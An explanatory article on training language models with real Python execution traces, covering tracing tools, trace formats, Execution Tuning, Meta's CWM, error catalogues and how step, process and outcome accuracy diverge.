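# Training language models on real execution traces to ground code reasoning

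## What is an execution trace, and when does a model's reasoning match it?

Training on execution traces is a family of methods for teaching large language models (LLMs) what programs do when they run. An LLM learns by predicting the next piece of text, and most of the text it learns programming from is source code, which contains instructions but no record of a computer carrying them out. If a user asks such a model what a short program does with a certain input, it will usually write a fluent step-by-step account, but it may give some variables values they never take when the program runs. To try to fix this, developers run real programs, record what happens at each step and turn the records into training data.

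Training on execution traces could make the model's final answers right more often, or make the steps it writes before them true more often, and either can happen without the other.

### What the interpreter does and what a trace keeps

Most of this work uses Python. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) describes how Python runs a program. Python parses the source text into a syntax tree and compiles the tree into bytecode, a sequence of small instructions. An evaluation loop then executes the bytecode and keeps a frame for every active function call. Each frame is an object that holds the call's variables and the code it is executing.

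A programmer can read these frames while the program runs. According to the *sys* page of the Python documentation, the built-in hook `sys.settrace` takes a function and has Python call it on entry to a function, just before a new line runs or a loop condition is checked again, on return, when an exception occurs and, on request, before each bytecode instruction. Because the line event comes before the line runs, a tracer can read a line's effect only at the next event. The Debugging Book, an online textbook, builds a tracer in a few lines of Python. It prints the line number, the function name and the local variables at every event, and a later version prints only the variables that changed. Tracing is slow (one of the book's tracers makes a small function run several hundred times slower), so programmers tend to turn it on to find a bug and then discard the output.

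An execution trace is a record of one program run that gives each executed line and the program state after it. The program state is the current position in the code and the values of the variables in scope at that point in the run. When researchers write the trace as a sequence of steps, they call the line executed at each step the action.

Ordinary training text contains almost no execution traces. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, observe that code datasets typically treat programs as "static strings". A repository stores a function's code, but not the path it follows or the values it computes, which vary with the input. A few fragments appear elsewhere in the training text, such as a sample result in a comment or an error message on a forum.

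The same researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, without training it on execution traces. They gave it the current state of a short program and asked for the state after the next line. It named the right next line 53.8% of the time and the right variable values 26.9% of the time, and it got the whole state right 10.6% of the time. Yet when it had to give only the function's final output, it was right 37.8% of the time. Part of the gap probably comes from the format, since the states included loop counters in a notation that was new to the model. Even so, the model seems unlikely to reach its answers by working out each state in turn.

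### Summing the odd numbers of a list

Here is a function that adds up the odd numbers in a list.

```python
1  def sum_odd(nums):
2      total = 0
3      for n in nums:
4          if n % 2 == 1:
5              total += n
6      return total
```

Line 4 tests whether dividing `n` by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, in other words whether `n` is odd. The call `sum_odd([3, 4, 5])` executes eleven lines:

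| Step | Action (executed line) | State after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | line 2, `total = 0` | total = 0 |
| 2 | line 3, `for n in nums` | total = 0, n = 3 |
| 3 | line 4, `if n % 2 == 1` | no change; the test succeeds |
| 4 | line 5, `total += n` | total = 3, n = 3 |
| 5 | line 3 | total = 3, n = 4 |
| 6 | line 4 | no change; the test fails |
| 7 | line 3 | total = 3, n = 5 |
| 8 | line 4 | no change; the test succeeds |
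| 9 | line 5 | total = 8, n = 5 |
| 10 | line 3 | no change; the list has run out |
| 11 | line 6, `return total` | the function returns 8 |

So the running total after each of the three numbers is 3, 3, and 8. The 4 doesn't change the total because the test fails at step 6 and the interpreter goes back to line 3 without running line 5.

Suppose a model generates an explanation in which the total is 3 after the first number, 7 after the second and 8 after the third, so the function returns 8. The answer is right, but the 7 is a false step, meaning a stated value or executed line that differs from what the interpreter records. The 7 also wrongly implies that line 5 ran for `n = 4`.

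The 8 is also odd because, although it is the correct total at that point, the model had just written 7, and 7 plus 5 is 12. The model may have recognised a familiar function and added 3 and 5 directly, without using the totals it had written.

### Four measures that come apart

Step accuracy is the share of individual predicted states or actions that match the interpreter's. If only the three totals count as steps, the account above scores two out of three. Process accuracy is the share of runs in which every predicted step matches, so this run counts as a failure. It counts as a success under outcome accuracy, which is the share of runs with the right final answer, regardless of the steps.

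The fourth property, causal faithfulness, holds when the model's answer depends on the steps it wrote, so that changing a step changes the answer. Unlike the first three, it can't be established by comparing the model's account with the interpreter's record. Testing it requires changing the 7, letting the model continue from there, and seeing what it answers. Researchers have run tests of this kind on trace-trained models. In this case, the jump from 7 to 8 is a reason to doubt that the answer depends on the written steps, but it isn't proof.

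Four imaginary accounts of the same call show how the measures can disagree. The last column assumes a result for the test.

| Totals the model writes | Its answer | Steps that match | Every step matches | Answer right | Answer after someone alters the second total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 8 | 8 | 2 of 3 | no | yes | still 8 |
| 3, 7, 12 | 12 | 1 of 3 | no | no | changes |
| 3, 3, 8 | 8 | 3 of 3 | yes | yes | still 8 |
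| 3, 3, 8 | 5 | 3 of 3 | yes | no | changes |

The model that writes 3, 7, 12 misjudges the 4 and then adds correctly. Its answer is wrong, but its steps are causally faithful, and a reader could find the mistake by checking them. If the model writes 3, 3, 8 but would have answered 8 regardless, the steps describe the program correctly without showing how the model got its answer. The account that ends in 5 is possible only if the return value doesn't count as the last step, because otherwise a run with every step right has the right answer by definition.

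Process accuracy can also be much lower than step accuracy, because one wrong step makes the whole run wrong. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a twenty-step run is entirely right only about 36% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so a model with better step accuracy can even have worse process accuracy. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B in several ways. One version, which predicts the next state from the current one alone, got 96.3% of single states and 73.3% of whole runs right. Another, which writes out the full history of the run, got only 86.4% of single states right but 75.5% of whole runs. The second version's errors probably cluster in the same runs, because once a written history goes wrong, many of its later states are wrong too.

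Researchers use "unfaithful" for two different faults. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026), a study of models that draw software diagrams, distinguishes whether a model's written reasoning reflects its underlying computation from whether that reasoning is internally sound. Other researchers call reasoning faithful when it agrees with what the program does. From here on, "unfaithful" means only that the written steps have no causal link to the answer, and "false" describes a step that contradicts the interpreter. Many papers also use "trace" for the model's own written reasoning, but here it means the interpreter's record unless it appears in the phrase "reasoning trace".

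### What the usual test checks and what training rewards

The test that comes up most often in this field looks at outcomes only. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, collected 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and the output it produces. In one half of the test, CRUXEval-O, the model sees the function and the input and must predict the output. (The other half asks for an input that would produce a given output.)

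To build the set, the researchers had Code Llama 34B, an open code model, write about 102,000 functions around 69 standard operations on strings, dictionaries and lists. They ran the functions to get the true outputs and kept those that a good programmer could work through in about a minute without notes. This filtering removed floating-point numbers, true division and nearly all arithmetic on large numbers. They then drew 800 of the remaining functions at random.

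One sample function strips every "a" from the end of a string and then every "e". On the input "xxxxaaee", the first operation does nothing because the string ends in "e", so the right output is "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", as if the "a"s had been at the end when the first operation ran. CRUXEval-O counts a prediction as correct if Python finds it equal to the true output, so its score measures outcome accuracy. In early 2024, GPT-4 scored 63% when it answered directly and 81% when it wrote out its reasoning first, though these figures are now mainly of historical interest. Gu and colleagues also estimate that the choice of functions alone adds noise of around 1.5 percentage points to a model's score, so a one-point difference between two methods may be noise.

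*Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Incremental Consistency, a measure that checks more than the output. It penalises a model for correctly answering a later question about a run after getting an earlier one wrong. A rule like this would penalise the account that goes 3, 7, 8.

Two kinds of training appear throughout the research. One is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers further train a model that has already learned from general text to reproduce example texts token by token (a token is a word or part of one). If the example is a trace of `sum_odd`, writing 7 instead of the second 3 counts as an error even when the last line is right.

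In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. An output-only reward depends only on the final answer, so the sequence 3, 7, 8 gets full marks, and the update can reinforce its false step along with the right answer.

### What goes wrong in models without this training

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed catalogue of the errors. It covers 427 Python programs, 164 from the HumanEval+ collection and 263 of medium or hard difficulty from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. Each program got twelve inputs: five ordinary ones, five edge cases such as empty lists or the largest permitted values, and two invalid ones that should raise an error. Four reasoning models from 2025 (DeepSeek-R1,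 OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet) worked through every case in writing and predicted the result, for a total of 20,496 predictions.

The models did well. Depending on the model, the collection and the kind of input, they were right in roughly 85% to 98% of cases. Three of the researchers then independently read the reasoning behind the wrong answers, marked the statement at which it first left the true execution, and labelled what had gone wrong overall. Summed over the four models, their counts for ordinary and edge-case inputs come to 1,400 errors:

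| Kind of error | Count | Share | An instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | 48% | 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 comes out as 9 |
| Indexing | 127 | 9% | a loop that never starts gets eleven passes |
| Misreported final output | 116 | 8% | the steps reach "aaayyyaba", the answer is "aaayyyaab" |
| Skipped statements | 113 | 8% | updates inside a loop go missing |
| Unchecked fact or rule | 99 | 7% | 2639 passes for a prime number |
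| Misread input | 97 | 7% | the model gets the length of the input wrong |
| Control flow | 89 | 6% | the model takes a false `if` condition for true |
| Built-in functions | 55 | 4% | the model gives a wrong MD5 hash |
| Hallucination | 34 | 2% | the model reports a time-out that never happens |

Abdollahi and colleagues write that control-flow errors rank second, but these errors rank seventh in the paper's counts. About half of the failures began at basic statements such as assignments and arithmetic updates. In the 116 misreported outputs, the steps were sound but the final answer was wrong, as in the fourth imaginary account.

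Traces may not fix all of these errors. A trace gives the correct state after every line, which is directly relevant to errors involving skipped statements, loop bounds and the branch an `if` takes. But for a line that multiplies two large numbers or computes a hash, the trace records only the states before and after, with no intermediate steps from which a model could learn the calculation. CRUXEval-O can't show whether traces help with such calculations, because its filters exclude most of the difficult arithmetic. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues found that most of the errors their trace-trained models still made on CRUXEval were in string indexing and basic string operations.

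Giving a model the correct result of a calculation it got wrong does not always fix its answer. For 439 computation errors, Abdollahi and colleagues wrote a small Python expression for the failed calculation, ran it, and gave the model the result along with the correct part of its own reasoning. This fixed 58% of the cases. In the others, the model failed to use the value properly, made a separate mistake with a loop or branch, or introduced a new error while revising.

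These programs are also short and self-contained. *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* (2026) tested models on tests from real Python libraries and found that even frontier models were only modestly good at predicting test results, memory use and running time.

The error study's larger limit is that the researchers labelled only predictions with a wrong final result, reasoning that a wrong output probably reflects a flaw in the steps behind it. This excludes predictions with a correct result, which were the great majority. A model that wrote 3, 7, 8 for `sum_odd([3, 4, 5])` would have counted as a success because its final result was correct.

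## How does a model learn to predict the interpreter's states directly?

The most direct way to use an execution trace is to give the model a program and an input, and train it to reproduce what the interpreter recorded for that run. The earliest work of this kind trained models to predict only the program's output, and the weaknesses of that approach help explain why later researchers added the intermediate states.

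### From printed results to line-by-line states

Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained a small recurrent network to predict what short Python programs print. They generated the programs at random from additions, subtractions, multiplications, assignments, conditions and simple loops, and every program printed a single integer. The network read each program one character at a time, carrying a fixed amount of memory forward, and then wrote the integer digit by digit. It was never given the intermediate values of the program's variables.

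One of Zaremba and Sutskever's test programs starts a variable at 1079, adds 4729 to it ten times and prints 48369. The network with the best training schedule predicted 48009. Its first two digits and its last digit are right, but one could get these without running the loop. A rough estimate gives the 48, and the last digit has to be the 9 of 1079 because adding a number ten times adds a multiple of ten. Zaremba and Sutskever note that a network could do fairly well on addition by memorising the sums of two-digit numbers and ignoring the carries, and they say they don't know how heavily theirs relied on memorisation.

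The scores in "Learning to Execute" are generous because the network was given the correct preceding digits before it predicted each digit, so an early mistake could not spoil the rest. By this measure, it reached 99% accuracy on adding two nine-digit numbers. The order of the training examples mattered a great deal. Going strictly from easy to hard programs sometimes worked worse than using hard ones from the start, and the best results came from gradually raising the difficulty while mixing in programs of all levels.

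Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, had the model write the intermediate states too. They argued that a Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, does a fixed amount of computation before it produces an answer, however long the program runs. Writing intermediate results first, in what they called a scratchpad, gives the model more computation and a place to keep values. For Python programs, they trained a model with 137 billion parameters to write each executed line, copied from the source, followed by the local variables and their values after that line. The program's output appears in the last state.

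On small synthetic programs, the fine-tuned model got 20% of outputs right when it answered directly and 41.5% when it wrote the trace first. The researchers then turned to MBPP, a set of 1,000 short programming problems with human-written solutions and three test cases each. The 374 training problems gave too few traces, so they had the model write 80 candidate solutions to each one and traced every candidate that ran without an error. Many of these programs presumably didn't solve the problem, but that does no harm here, since the traces still correctly record what the programs did. They later added traces of competition programs and about nine million examples that each showed a single line of code and the values of the variables before and after it ran.

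| Training data | Direct answer: output right | Scratchpad: output right | Scratchpad: whole trace right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 374 MBPP problems | 22.0% | 24.6% | 6.7% |
| plus 17,000 programs written by the model | 12.3% | 35.5% | 26.8% |
| plus competition programs and single lines | not tested | 46.0% | 41.9% |

The extra programs made direct answers worse but traces much better. The share of fully correct traces also rose faster than the share of correct outputs, so the two shares ended up close together. All these figures come from the 212 of 500 test problems whose traces fit within the model's 512-token output limit.

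In a side experiment on long addition, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned to write out the carries and trained them further to give sums directly. These models did no better than models that had only ever given sums directly. So at least for addition, seeing the steps in training helped little unless the model also wrote them at test time. Trace training also made the Python model worse at writing programs. It solved 54% of the MBPP problems afterwards, compared with 62% before.

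Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Code Execution with Pre-trained Language Models*, moved traces into pretraining. Their model, CodeExecutor, is a much smaller Transformer already trained on code. They continued its pretraining by having it write the number of each executed line and the value of every variable after that line ran. Most code from public repositories won't run by itself because it needs files, inputs or packages, so they started from competition submissions and generated variants with twelve mutation rules, each of which makes one small change.

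One rule swaps comparison operators. In `sum_odd`, it could turn `==` into `!=`, so the function adds the even numbers and returns 4 for `[3, 4, 5]`. Another rule exits a loop during its first pass, so the function returns 0. These small edits to the program greatly change its trace, which should make it harder for a model to predict traces from a program's appearance.

CodeExecutor was trained on about 9 million single-line examples, 3.4 million variants of code from the official Python tutorial, and 2.8 million mutated competition programs. As in 2014, mixing easy and hard examples helped. A version trained on the three sets one after another, without returning to earlier sets, predicted 79.5% of tutorial outputs correctly after the second set but only 7.9% after the third. CodeExecutor, which kept earlier examples in the mix, predicted 76.4% correctly.

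The harder test used 19,541 unmutated programs for 39 problems that were absent from the training data. CodeExecutor predicted the correct output for 48.1% of them and the whole trace for 33.4%. Codex, a much larger OpenAI model that saw three examples in its prompt, predicted 17.5% of the outputs correctly. Two programmers checked 50 of CodeExecutor's traces by hand and found that it was right on 57 of 60 conditional statements but only 10 of 19 string operations. Liu and colleagues also mention two complicated programs that contain the same line, `alpha = list('abcdefg')`. The model predicted the right value in one and a wrong value in the other. An interpreter would produce the same value in both, so the model's prediction must have depended on surrounding code that doesn't affect the result.

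### Where Execution Tuning gets its traces

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues extended the scratchpad method with far more data, longer traces and several new formats. They call the procedure Execution Tuning, and most of their models start from Llama 3.1 8B.

A function needs arguments to be traced, and functions in public code seldom come with any. The researchers extracted functions from ordinary Python code, along with their imports and helper functions, and prompted Llama 3 8B to write unit tests, short pieces of code that call a function with sample arguments. They also used fuzzing, which automatically generates large numbers of inputs. They discarded inputs that caused errors and filtered the rest by how many of the function's lines they reached and how similar the tests were. This left about 300,000 functions with an average of six inputs each, for more than 1.5 million runs.

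The interpreter supplies the expected outputs, so nobody had to write them down. But because the researchers discarded inputs that caused errors, the training traces contain no runs that end in an error.

Their tracer uses `sys.settrace` to record calls, returns, lines and bytecode instructions. It follows calls into helper functions from the same file, but not into imported libraries or code written in C, which includes most of Python's built-in functions. For example, the trace shows a call to `sorted` returning a new, sorted list in one step, without showing how the list was sorted.

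*CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes another way to collect traces, without a hook like `sys.settrace`. A language model rewrites a program to print its own state at 15 to 25 points, and writes a few tests to run it on. Programs in any language can print, so the approach could extend well beyond Python. However, it records state only at the chosen points, and about three quarters of the files are discarded because their traces are empty or inconsistent.

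### Three ways to write down the same run

The same trace can be turned into training text in different ways. In the full format, which follows Nye and colleagues, the model writes every executed line followed by all the local variables. In the compact format, it writes only the variables that changed. Both formats build up a history of the whole run that the model can look back at.

In the dynamic format, the model receives only the program, the call and the current state. It predicts the next state, which then replaces the current one. Here is `sum_odd([3, 4, 5])` in all three formats, in slightly simplified notation. The full and dynamic formats would also repeat `nums = [3, 4, 5]` in every state.

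| Line executed | Full: the model adds | Compact: the model adds | Dynamic: the new state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, `total = 0` | total = 0 | total = 0 | next line 3; total = 0 |
| 3, `for n in nums` | total = 0, n = 3 | n = 3 | next line 4; total = 0, n = 3, pass 1 |
| 4, `if n % 2 == 1` | total = 0, n = 3 | no change | next line 5; total = 0, n = 3, pass 1 |
| 5, `total += n` | total = 3, n = 3 | total = 3 | next line 3; total = 3, n = 3, pass 1 |
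| 3 | total = 3, n = 4 | n = 4 | next line 4; total = 3, n = 4, pass 2 |
| 4 | total = 3, n = 4 | no change | next line 3; total = 3, n = 4, pass 2 |
| 3 | total = 3, n = 5 | n = 5 | next line 4; total = 3, n = 5, pass 3 |
| 4 | total = 3, n = 5 | no change | next line 5; total = 3, n = 5, pass 3 |
| 5 | total = 8, n = 5 | total = 8 | next line 3; total = 8, n = 5, pass 3 |
| 3 | total = 8, n = 5 | no change | next line 6; total = 8, n = 5 |
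| 6, `return total` | returns 8 | returns 8 | returned 8 |

The state includes the pass number because Python keeps a loop's position outside the local variables. In the call `sum_odd([4, 4, 4])`, `total` stays at 0 and `n` stays at 4 on every pass. Without the pass number, the three states would look the same, and a model that is given only one of them couldn't tell whether the list had run out. In the full and compact formats, the model can count the earlier passes.

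The dynamic format also works for single bytecode instructions. Python runs `total += n` as about four instructions. It puts the value of `total` on a stack, a temporary pile of values, puts `n` on top, adds the two and stores the result in `total`. At this level, each state includes the stack. The researchers also trained versions that predict the state up to ten lines or instructions ahead. When such a model runs a program, it predicts states at several distances and keeps the prediction with the highest confidence.

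### Single steps and whole runs

Before training, Llama 3.1 8B had trouble predicting single states in every version of the dynamic format. The figures below are for CRUXEval and count a state as correct only if all of it, including the position and variables, matches the interpreter's.

| What the model predicts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| State after the next line | 10.6% | 96.3% |
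| State one to ten lines ahead | 1.8% | 79.0% |
| State after the next bytecode instruction | 2.8% | 98.8% |

After training, the next-line version predicted the right next line 99.5% of the time and the right variable values 97.7% of the time, so most of its remaining mistakes were in the values. A model can also learn to predict the previous state from the current one. One version's accuracy on this task rose from 11% to 87.9%.

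The table below gives outcome accuracy and then process accuracy for whole runs, with the average number of steps in the runs a model got right. The MBPP columns cover just under 100 functions with nested loops, which the researchers chose because they run for longer.

| Format | CRUXEval-O: outcome / process | Steps | MBPP: outcome / process | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 49.3% / none | 1 | 47.3% / none | 1 |
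| Full | 78.7% / 75.5% | 10.8 lines | 64.5% / 64.5% | 58.2 lines |
| Compact | 79.7% / 76.6% | 11.8 lines | 77.4% / 76.3% | 73.9 lines |
| Compact, entering helper functions | not tested | | 80.6% / 74.2% | 73.9 lines |
| Dynamic, next line | 73.3% / 73.3% | 8.3 lines | 73.1% / 73.1% | 73.8 lines |
| Dynamic, next instruction | 73.5% / 73.5% | 38.8 instructions | 78.5% / 78.5% | 351.3 instructions |
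| Dynamic, jumping ahead by lines | 60.8% / 60.8% | 2.9 predictions | 43% / 43% | 15.4 predictions |

Fine-tuning on outputs alone raised the model's score on CRUXEval-O from 37.8% to 49.3%. Every version that writes out the interpreter's states did better, most by more than 20 points. These results fit the 2021 addition experiment, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from what the model learned from the traces and how much from the extra computation it does while writing them. The gain is also narrow, since Armengol-Estapé and colleagues found no clear improvement in code generation when they added traces to a general mix of coding examples.

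The full format does about as well as the compact one on CRUXEval-O but falls 13 points behind on the longer MBPP runs. Repeating every variable at every line uses many tokens, and the models could handle at most 8,192. The differences among the better formats on MBPP are too small to rank them, since each function is worth about one percentage point.

On CRUXEval-O, the next-line dynamic model trails the full format by about 5 points. The researchers attribute most of the gap to string indexing. A model with a history can look up the character from the previous pass and move on by one, whereas the dynamic model has to count from the start of the string every time. Bytecode helps little with this, because a single instruction that calls a built-in string function can't be broken into smaller steps. It seems to help more on MBPP, where lines often contain several calculations.

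Skipping ahead to a later state saves the model many steps but makes its answers worse. A reader can also check less of the model's work, because its account leaves out the skipped states.

In two of the formats, some right answers follow a false step. One of these, the compact format that enters helper functions, gave more right answers than the plain compact format (80.6% against 77.4%) but fewer wholly correct runs (74.2% against 76.3%). Each difference amounts to only two or three functions, so the evidence is weak, but it shows that the two measures can move in opposite directions when the training text changes.

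In every dynamic version, outcome and process accuracy are equal, so no run with an incorrect state ended in the right answer. This is roughly what one would expect, since the only state the model sees is the last one. But it also sees the program and the original call, so it could ignore the state and work out the answer from scratch. The equality may also be partly due to how the researchers scored the runs, so it doesn't establish causal faithfulness.

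### Runs of thousands of steps

Few runs in either test are longer than 100 lines. To test longer runs, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues used three small functions whose running time depends on the input. One counts the steps of the Collatz sequence, which halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops at 1. Another is a binary counter made of four true-or-false variables. The last computes Fibonacci numbers. They renamed all three functions `f` so the model couldn't recognise them by name. They tried nine inputs between 4 and 3038 on the first two functions, and only the five smallest of these on the Fibonacci function.

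| Format | Collatz | Binary counter | Fibonacci | Longest correct run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 5 | none written |
| Full | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 5 | 88 lines |
| Compact | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 5 | 479 lines |
| Dynamic, next line | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 5 | 14,055 lines |

With the full format, the model solves the same Collatz and Fibonacci inputs that it can answer directly. The format helps it solve more inputs only on the binary counter. The dynamic format lets the model handle much longer runs because the text doesn't grow with the run. For the binary counter with input 3038, the model made 14,055 correct predictions in a row.

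That is impressive, but the run is very repetitive. Four true-or-false variables have only sixteen combinations, so the counter goes through the same cycle about 190 times. Apart from the loop variable and the pass number, which keep rising, the model has to keep predicting the same few changes correctly.

The model also failed on the same function with the input 2620. That run goes through the same values, pass by pass, as the first 2,620 passes of the longer run, which the model got right. The runs differ only in the input, which stays visible in the prompt, and in when the loop has to stop, so one or both of these must have caused the failure. With so few inputs, it is hard to say how often this would happen.

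The versions that jump ahead were less reliable here. One matched the next-line model on Collatz with about 40% of the steps but solved only one of the nine binary counter inputs. It solved all nine when the researchers used the true states to pick the best jumps, though anyone who has those states doesn't need the model. This result shows that good predictions were available, but the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones they were.

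### How errors compound

A model that gets 96.3% of single states right gets only 73.3% of whole runs right because every step in a run must be right. For any run, the chance of this is the chance that the first step is right, times the chance that the second is right given that the first was, and so on to the end. If each of these chances is the same number p, regardless of the line or how far into the run it comes, the product for n steps is p^n.

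For the next-line model on CRUXEval-O, p is 0.963 and the average run has 8.3 lines. The formula gives 0.963^8.3, or about 73%, almost exactly the observed figure. That looks like strong support, but the same sum for other models and tests comes out quite differently:

| Model and test | Step accuracy | Steps | Formula gives | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next line, CRUXEval-O | 96.3% | 8.3 | 73% | 73.3% |
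| Next instruction, CRUXEval-O | 98.8% | 38.8 | 63% | 73.5% |
| Full format, CRUXEval-O | 86.4% | 10.8 | 21% | 75.5% |
| Next line, MBPP | 96.3% (from CRUXEval) | 73.8 | 6% | 73.1% |

The close match in the top row is partly luck. The average of 8.3 lines covers only the runs the model got right, and the failed runs were probably longer. The compact format's correct runs on the same functions average 11.8 lines, which gives 64% in the formula. Variation in length, however, raises the expected accuracy. If half the runs had 2 lines and half had 14.6, the average would still be 8.3, but the model would get 75% of them right, because accuracy rises more on the short runs than it falls on the long ones.

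The formula also assumes that all lines are equally hard. Because most errors on CRUXEval involve strings, some programs are nearly certain to fail and others nearly certain to succeed. Loops add to this effect, because a model that can work out `n % 2 == 1` for 3 and 4 will very likely manage it for 5, so a hundred passes through an easy loop don't carry a hundred separate risks. By the formula, the next-line model would need a step accuracy of about 99.6% to get 73.1% of the MBPP runs right at 73.8 lines each, well above its average on CRUXEval.

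The derivation should use the model's accuracy on steps that follow only correct steps. For the full format, that would be about 97.4%, calculated from the 75.5% of runs that were entirely correct. The 86.4% figure is the wrong one to use because it includes everything the model wrote after its first mistake.

Solving the same formula for n shows that the last few points of step accuracy greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete without a mistake. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive that, at step accuracy p, a model's chance of finishing without a mistake drops to s after ln(s) / ln(p) steps. With s at one half, that is about 18 steps at 96.3% accuracy, about 69 at 99% and about 690 at 99.9%. For an even chance of completing 14,055 steps, a model would have to average no more than one error in about 20,000 steps.

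Sinha and colleagues also tested the assumption that accuracy stays constant. They gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as words came in, a task rather like `sum_odd` without the code. Then they replaced some of a model's earlier totals with wrong ones. The more wrong totals the history contained, the more mistakes the model made at the hundredth turn, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a step as right whenever the model added correctly to the previous total, whether or not that total was correct. Accuracy also fell somewhat over time when the whole history was correct. Larger models were still affected by past mistakes, but models that reasoned before each answer were not.

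None of those models had special training on execution traces, so the result may not carry over. If it does, a false value in the full or compact format makes further mistakes more likely, as well as making the later states that build on it wrong. The dynamic format doesn't keep past states, so the model has no record of its mistakes, but it also has no earlier correct states to go back to.

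## What is a code world model, and how accurate are its simulated runs?

In the dynamic format, a model sees the current state of a program and predicts the next one. Researchers who train robots and game-playing systems call a model of this kind a world model. Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *CWM*, define it as a "learned transition function between states conditioned on actions". If s is the current state and a is an action, the world itself determines the next state s′ by some rule:

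s′ = T(s, a)

A world model is a network that learns from recorded transitions to imitate T, the function that maps a state s and an action a to the next state s′. For a Python program, s holds the values of the variables, a is the line that runs, and the interpreter supplies the true s′. In `sum_odd`, for example, running `total += n` when total = 3 and n = 5 gives total = 8 and n = 5.

The comparison with games is imperfect because a player chooses each move, whereas the code and the current state determine which line of a program runs next. A model that simulates a whole run therefore has to predict the actions (the lines that run) as well as the states, and it can get either wrong.

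Describing traces as "states and actions" puts program runs in the same form as other kinds of interaction with a computer, though it adds no information to the traces. Copet and colleagues also recorded 3 million sessions in which a language model tried to fix bugs in software projects. In these sessions, the actions are commands and file edits, and the observations are the computer's responses. They kept the failed attempts because these still accurately record how the computer responded. They hope a model that can predict what code and commands do will be better at choosing which to write.

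### Where CWM's traces come from

Meta released its code world model, CWM, in September 2025. It has 32 billion parameters, four times as many as the Llama model used for Execution Tuning. According to its model card, Meta's *Code World Model (CWM)*, it was trained on more than 200 million traces of Python programs, is for non-commercial research, and isn't suitable as a chat assistant.

Most of the traces come from over 120 million Python functions that Copet and colleagues collected online, about 400 times as many as in Execution Tuning. As in the earlier work, they generated the inputs with fuzzing and a language model.

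The researchers also had Llama 3.1 70B write solutions to programming-contest problems. They kept a balance of right and wrong solutions and ran them on the contests' test inputs. After dropping runs of more than 10,000 lines and traces larger than a megabyte, they had 33,000 programs and 70,000 traces.

Real software projects were harder to trace, because a project usually needs particular packages and settings before it will run. Copet and colleagues built more than 35,000 container images, each a packaged copy of a project with everything it needs to run. A language model set up some projects by following their documentation. For others, the researchers reused the scripts that many GitHub projects have for running their tests automatically. They then traced the unit tests of more than 21,000 images. For some projects they also traced older versions, which gave about 70,000 traced versions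 in all.

A single test can set off a long chain of function calls, so the researchers cut these recordings into traces of individual functions. When one function called another, they chose at random whether to keep the inner function's lines in the outer trace or move them to a separate one. The outer traces therefore show some calls line by line and others as single steps. The training data also includes prose descriptions of many of the function and contest runs.

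### How CWM writes a run

Each trace begins with the source code and a comment that marks where the run starts, followed by one frame for each event. Separator tokens mark the start of a frame, its type (a call, a new line, a return or an exception) and the point where the state ends and the line of code begins. With exception frames, the format can also record runs that raise errors, which Execution Tuning left out of its data.

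In a call frame or a line frame, the model first writes the local variables as they are just before the line runs, and then the line itself. It writes two dots in place of any value that hasn't changed since the previous frame. A return frame has no variables, only the line and the returned value. In simplified notation, the trace of `sum_odd([3, 4, 5])` starts and ends like this:

| Frame | Local variables before the line runs | Line of code |
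|---|---|---|
| call | nums = [3, 4, 5] | `def sum_odd(nums):` |
| line | nums = .. | `total = 0` |
| line | nums = .., total = 0 | `for n in nums:` |
| line | nums = .., total = .., n = 3 | `if n % 2 == 1:` |
| line | nums = .., total = .., n = .. | `total += n` |
| line | nums = .., total = 3, n = .. | `for n in nums:` |
| (six more line frames) | | |
| return | none; returned value 8 | `return total` |

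The 3 that `total += n` produces appears one row further down. The dots keep the trace short, but to find a variable's current value, the model has to look back to the last frame that showed it. CWM therefore closely resembles the compact format, because it predicts from the written history of the run, whereas a world model by definition needs only the latest state, as the dynamic format does.

The tracer doesn't record global variables, which belong to the whole file rather than to one function. It also doesn't record side effects, such as printing a message or writing a file. If a function saves a customer's order to a database and returns nothing, its trace doesn't show that the order was saved.

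These gaps also mean that the recorded state doesn't always determine the next one. For example, the line `price = cost * rate` might use a global variable `rate` that another part of the program sets. Two runs can then have identical traces up to this line but give `price` different values, so no model could predict both from the trace alone, however well it had learned Python.

Even local variables can be partly hidden. Beck and colleagues, who adopted CWM's notation, explain that the notation stores each object as the text Python uses to display it. Unless a programmer has defined more informative text, Python displays only the object's class name and a memory address, so the trace won't show changes inside the object. CRUXEval's short functions mostly work on plain strings, lists and dictionaries, so scores on them barely measure the effects of any of these gaps.

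### Why the traces enter at mid-training

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model on traces. Copet and colleagues added traces earlier, during mid-training, a phase between general pretraining and instruction tuning that uses a chosen mix of data. They trained CWM on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on another 5 trillion in mid-training. World-model data, chiefly the traces and the recorded repair sessions, made up 30% of the mid-training data. Other code made up 40%, and the remaining 30% repeated the pretraining mix, which was essential for maintaining the model's scores on standard tests.

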